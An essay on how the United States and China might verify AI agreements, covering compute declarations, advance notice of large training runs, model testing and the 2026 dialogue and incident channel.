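*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on AI strategy, gives this as a reason why predictions based on hardware keep failing. It also describes a DeepSeek theorem-proving system in which a 671-billion-parameter model breaks the problem into steps and a model about a hundredth of that size searches for the proofs. Some of the system's skill comes from how DeepSeek combined the two models, which a record of either training run would not reveal.

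Models can also do better when they use more compute to answer a question. If a model breaks into a certain kind of network in 5 percent of attempts, 100 independent attempts have a better than 99 percent chance of at least one success. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also benefit from extra compute. Daley points out that a country can gain new capabilities this way without a new training run to declare.

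Testing the models directly avoids these problems but can underestimate their capabilities. Testers find only the skills they know how to draw out, and a model that fails a task today may succeed later with better tools. A government that wanted to look weak could also hand over an older model. To detect this, inspectors could compare digital fingerprints of the tested model and the model a company runs, but only on computers they could access.

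| What a country declares | How its rival could check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| How many advanced chips it has | Sales records, power use, visits | Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad |
| That no training run exceeded a limit | Signed logs from the chips | Undeclared chips, or a run split between sites |
| What a model can do | Tests of the model | Skills the testers failed to draw out, and models withheld from them |
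| How it will use the model | No technical method | A change of mind |

### Advance notice without a limit

Daley proposed in August 2026 that the two countries might accept something less than a limit on AI. In his reference case, they would warn each other about large training runs, but each could still train whatever it liked. The arrangement would work like this:

1. Each country passes laws that make its laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters keep records that nobody can secretly alter.
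2. A developer declares any training run above an agreed amount of compute before starting it, and accepts monitoring during the run.
3. A technical body run by both governments receives a narrow set of records and compares them with chip inventories and other evidence.
4. If something doesn't fit, the technical body can ask for limited access to the site.
5. If it finds a serious breach, the other country responds in a way both agreed beforehand, for example by demanding closer inspections or suspending access to its market.

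If China declared a training run ten times larger than any before, American officials would have time to prepare for the resulting model, though they would not learn how good it would be. If China declared nothing and the monitoring worked, American officials could stop planning for a giant secret run, but they would still have to allow for better algorithms.

Monitors have to detect an undeclared training run early enough for the other government to respond before it finishes. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would pass a threshold of 10^26 calculations after about 29 days and finish training after 90. If monitors noticed the run within a month of its passing the threshold, the other government would have about a month to respond. If they took three months, the model would already exist and its owner could have copied it. Daley therefore wants chips that report during training and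 a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

A developer could also split a run among ten sites, each below the threshold, or use chips in a third country. Catching split runs requires a rule for adding sites together. Covering third countries requires the cooperation of every country that hosts many advanced chips, and Daley leaves those countries out of his case to keep the bargain simple.

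### Three inspections or seven

Governments also have to decide how much proof is enough. Daley gives the example of the early 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, but the United States asked for seven.

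Neither number followed from the science. Suppose, for illustration, that seismographs recorded 50 ambiguous tremors a year and one of them was a secret test. Inspectors who picked sites at random would have a 6 percent chance of finding it with three visits and 14 percent with seven. If other intelligence narrowed the list to ten tremors, the chances would rise to 30 and 70 percent. Better seismographs could change these figures, but a president would still have to decide whether 70 percent was enough, based on how much harm he thought a secret test would do.

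The Soviets, for their part, worried that inspectors could spy. The negotiators also disagreed on other issues, including how the inspections would work, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty the two countries signed later that year allowed underground tests, which inspectors would have been needed to police under a complete ban.

A country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley describes how opponents of a complete ban on nuclear tests assumed that this would be easy and argued that any chance of cheating ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed how hard the cavity would be to dig and how much a country would lose if caught cheating.

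Opponents of an AI agreement could raise many similar questions, such as how large a secret training run would have to be before monitors found it, how certain detection should be, and what happens when new algorithms make the threshold obsolete. These questions are reasonable, but a politician who wanted to block the agreement could also ask them and reject every answer.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

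Daley's main argument is that attempts to solve one of these problems can make the others worse. Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in arms control generally, but AI makes it harder to manage because it also helps analysts extract secrets from data.

If China agreed to give the technical body weekly totals of the compute its laboratories used, American analysts could combine them with satellite images, power consumption, job advertisements and published research to work out when the next Chinese model was due. Gaps in the totals might show how often Chinese data centres break down. China would also have to consider what analysts with more powerful AI might infer from the same records in five years.

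China might offer only yearly totals because it worries about spying. But a laboratory can train a model and copy it in much less than a year, so American officials would be less sure that China was complying. Members of Congress who disliked the agreement could cite this to demand inspectors inside the data centres, which would make Beijing even more worried about spying.

In this way, a technical improvement that helps one side detect cheating can make an agreement less likely. The size of this effect is unknown because no such agreement exists. The 1987 missile treaty shows that rivals can sometimes settle for limited access, although a sensor at a factory gate reveals much less than a record of a laboratory's computing.

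Daley suggests designing the monitoring to separate evidence of compliance from other information, and letting the inspected country check what its rival collected and kept. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but considers the approach unproven against a hostile state. He also wants experts from both countries to test possible monitoring systems before negotiators take fixed positions. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, and countries later used its work in the 1996 treaty banning all of them. The group took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI.

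*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* is more hopeful about technology. It expects AI to produce provably secure software, which would let rivals check selected facts while keeping the rest private. Like Patell and Guest, it sees some value in uncertainty, because a country sure it was losing might take extreme measures. On this view, giving notice of large training runs is safer than fully comparing the two countries' AI, because it prevents surprises without revealing who is ahead.

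### A leader that expects to stay ahead

A country will give advance notice only if it gains more from being warned of its rival's progress than from surprising its rival. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government sees a 20 percent chance each year that its rival will surprise it, and that having to respond in an emergency would mean a loss of 10 points. Warning that prevents this loss is worth 2 points a year. If keeping its own training runs secret is worth only 1 point a year, because its rival soon catches up anyway, the government will agree to exchange notice. It would refuse if secrecy were worth more than 2 points.

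Now suppose the leading country thinks secrecy also gives it a 2 percent chance of a lasting monopoly worth 100 points. Secrecy is now worth 3 points, so the country stays out, even though it thinks a monopoly is very unlikely. Daley acknowledges that no verification method can create a common interest where there isn't one.

The small gap between released American and Chinese models suggests that secrecy gains the United States little, but American officials may expect more from it. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models and guessed that China's chip industry was "probably many years behind", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

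### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Even if both governments wanted an agreement, they might have nothing they could safely let each other inspect. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons need facilities that do little else, whereas military and civilian AI often use the same models and data centres. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets.

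Vaynman and Volpe's earlier comparison of missiles and biological weapons, which Daley summarises, illustrates the difficulty. A missile silo is large and immobile, and it has one obvious purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the company that owns it may have valuable secrets unrelated to weapons. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no permanent inspection system, partly because of this difficulty and partly because of disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls.

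Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI distinguishable from civilian AI instead of trying to limit AI. The leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and set standards for doing this, such as watermarks that others can verify, separate hardware or particular safety procedures. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments might pay more for approved products, help with the costs and shut other companies out of valuable markets.

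If the cartel made Chinese military AI run on distinctive hardware, American analysts would be less likely to mistake a new cloud service for a weapons project. It would help less with general models, because anyone using one for an attack would not add a watermark disclosing that use. Losing access to markets is also a weak threat against a secret military laboratory that sells nothing, or against Chinese and American companies that already can't sell much of their best AI in each other's country.

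### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole approach. Their paper, published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, accuses both governments of a "category error" in treating AI as a type of weapon that inspectors can count and treaties can cap. They see it as a general capability that depends on chips, factories, talent and energy. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector would find nothing changed. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument, which doesn't make it any better or worse.)

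They also think an agreement would favour China. Courts would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party could let Chinese companies cheat. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of later treaties. Because China is behind in models and chips, it would also gain from anything that slowed everyone down. Instead of an agreement, they recommend that the United States deny China advanced chips, tools and talent.

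The argument about counting is strong against a cap on capabilities but weaker against advance notice, which would not slow American laboratories or require anyone to separate military models from civilian ones. Cheating would still matter, because the United States would give honest warnings and might receive false ones. But American officials would also check Chinese declarations against their own intelligence, and a false declaration would harm the United States less than a broken promise to stop.

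Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on tracking hardware, and they acknowledge that the United States polices smuggled and rented chips poorly today. If Washington can fix these problems well enough to enforce export controls, it will have built part of what it needs to verify an agreement on compute. Until then, both the controls and an agreement would be hard to enforce.

### The September agreement

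American and Chinese officials discussed AI in New York on September 20, 2026, during trade talks led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported that the subjects included sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats. Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25, and both governments published what they had agreed.

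*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the White House and China's State Council. Each announces a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. The White House statement calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and schedules the next round "by November", while the State Council's calls it AI and schedules the round "in November". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had announced that both countries would use Trump's term. The two governments' public accounts therefore differed even on the name.

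Neither text requires governments or companies to disclose AI capabilities, and neither mentions training runs, test results or inspections. Berkowitz added that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, and what each side would tell the other.

According to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), Bessent said in a speech in New York on November 10 that the dialogue should protect both countries and prevent misunderstandings, and that the channel should let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them. If the two countries used similar tests, they could compare results, though each would still have to trust the other's testers.

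A channel for reporting AI incidents could be valuable even without verification. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by mistake, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. But Chinese officials would have to trust the caller, with no agreed way to check the account. The call would also reveal that the agent could break into a power company, so a government that wanted to hide such a capability would have a reason not to report the most important incidents.

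A week after Bessent's speech, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By early December, no public report had clearly confirmed that the November round had taken place.

### How China describes the talks

Chinese officials have presented the dialogue as part of managing trade. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a commerce ministry spokesperson called the New York discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Trade officials are used to exchanging concessions, so they may try to trade information about Chinese models for easier access to chips. They are less able to arrange inspections of laboratories that work with the army.

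Chinese experts have been fairly optimistic, at least in public. A commentary published by Fudan University (2026) after Trump's visit to Beijing in May called the long-term prospects for AI cooperation promising and credited the visit with making dialogue on the subject more pragmatic.

State media and other commentators were more suspicious. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that they thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also expected more American controls, which they thought would push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If Beijing takes a request for talks as a sign of weakness, American officials may hesitate to ask for more openness, even when both countries would benefit.

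### Human control over military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulating AI could hold back innovation, and that Xi called for the technology to remain under human control.

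The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

The understanding covers how armed forces use AI, so it does not oblige either country to reveal what its AI can do. Compliance would also be very hard to check. An officer who studies a recommended strike for ten minutes leaves much the same record as one who approves it without reading, and an army could change its software to skip the approval in wartime. Either country could gain from complying even if the other did not, since compliance reduces the risk that a software error starts a war, but neither could safely rely on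 the other to comply.

On the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Such rules make it harder to persuade Chinese leaders to accept a deal on compute, because China would be declaring its hardware to the government that is trying to restrict it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).
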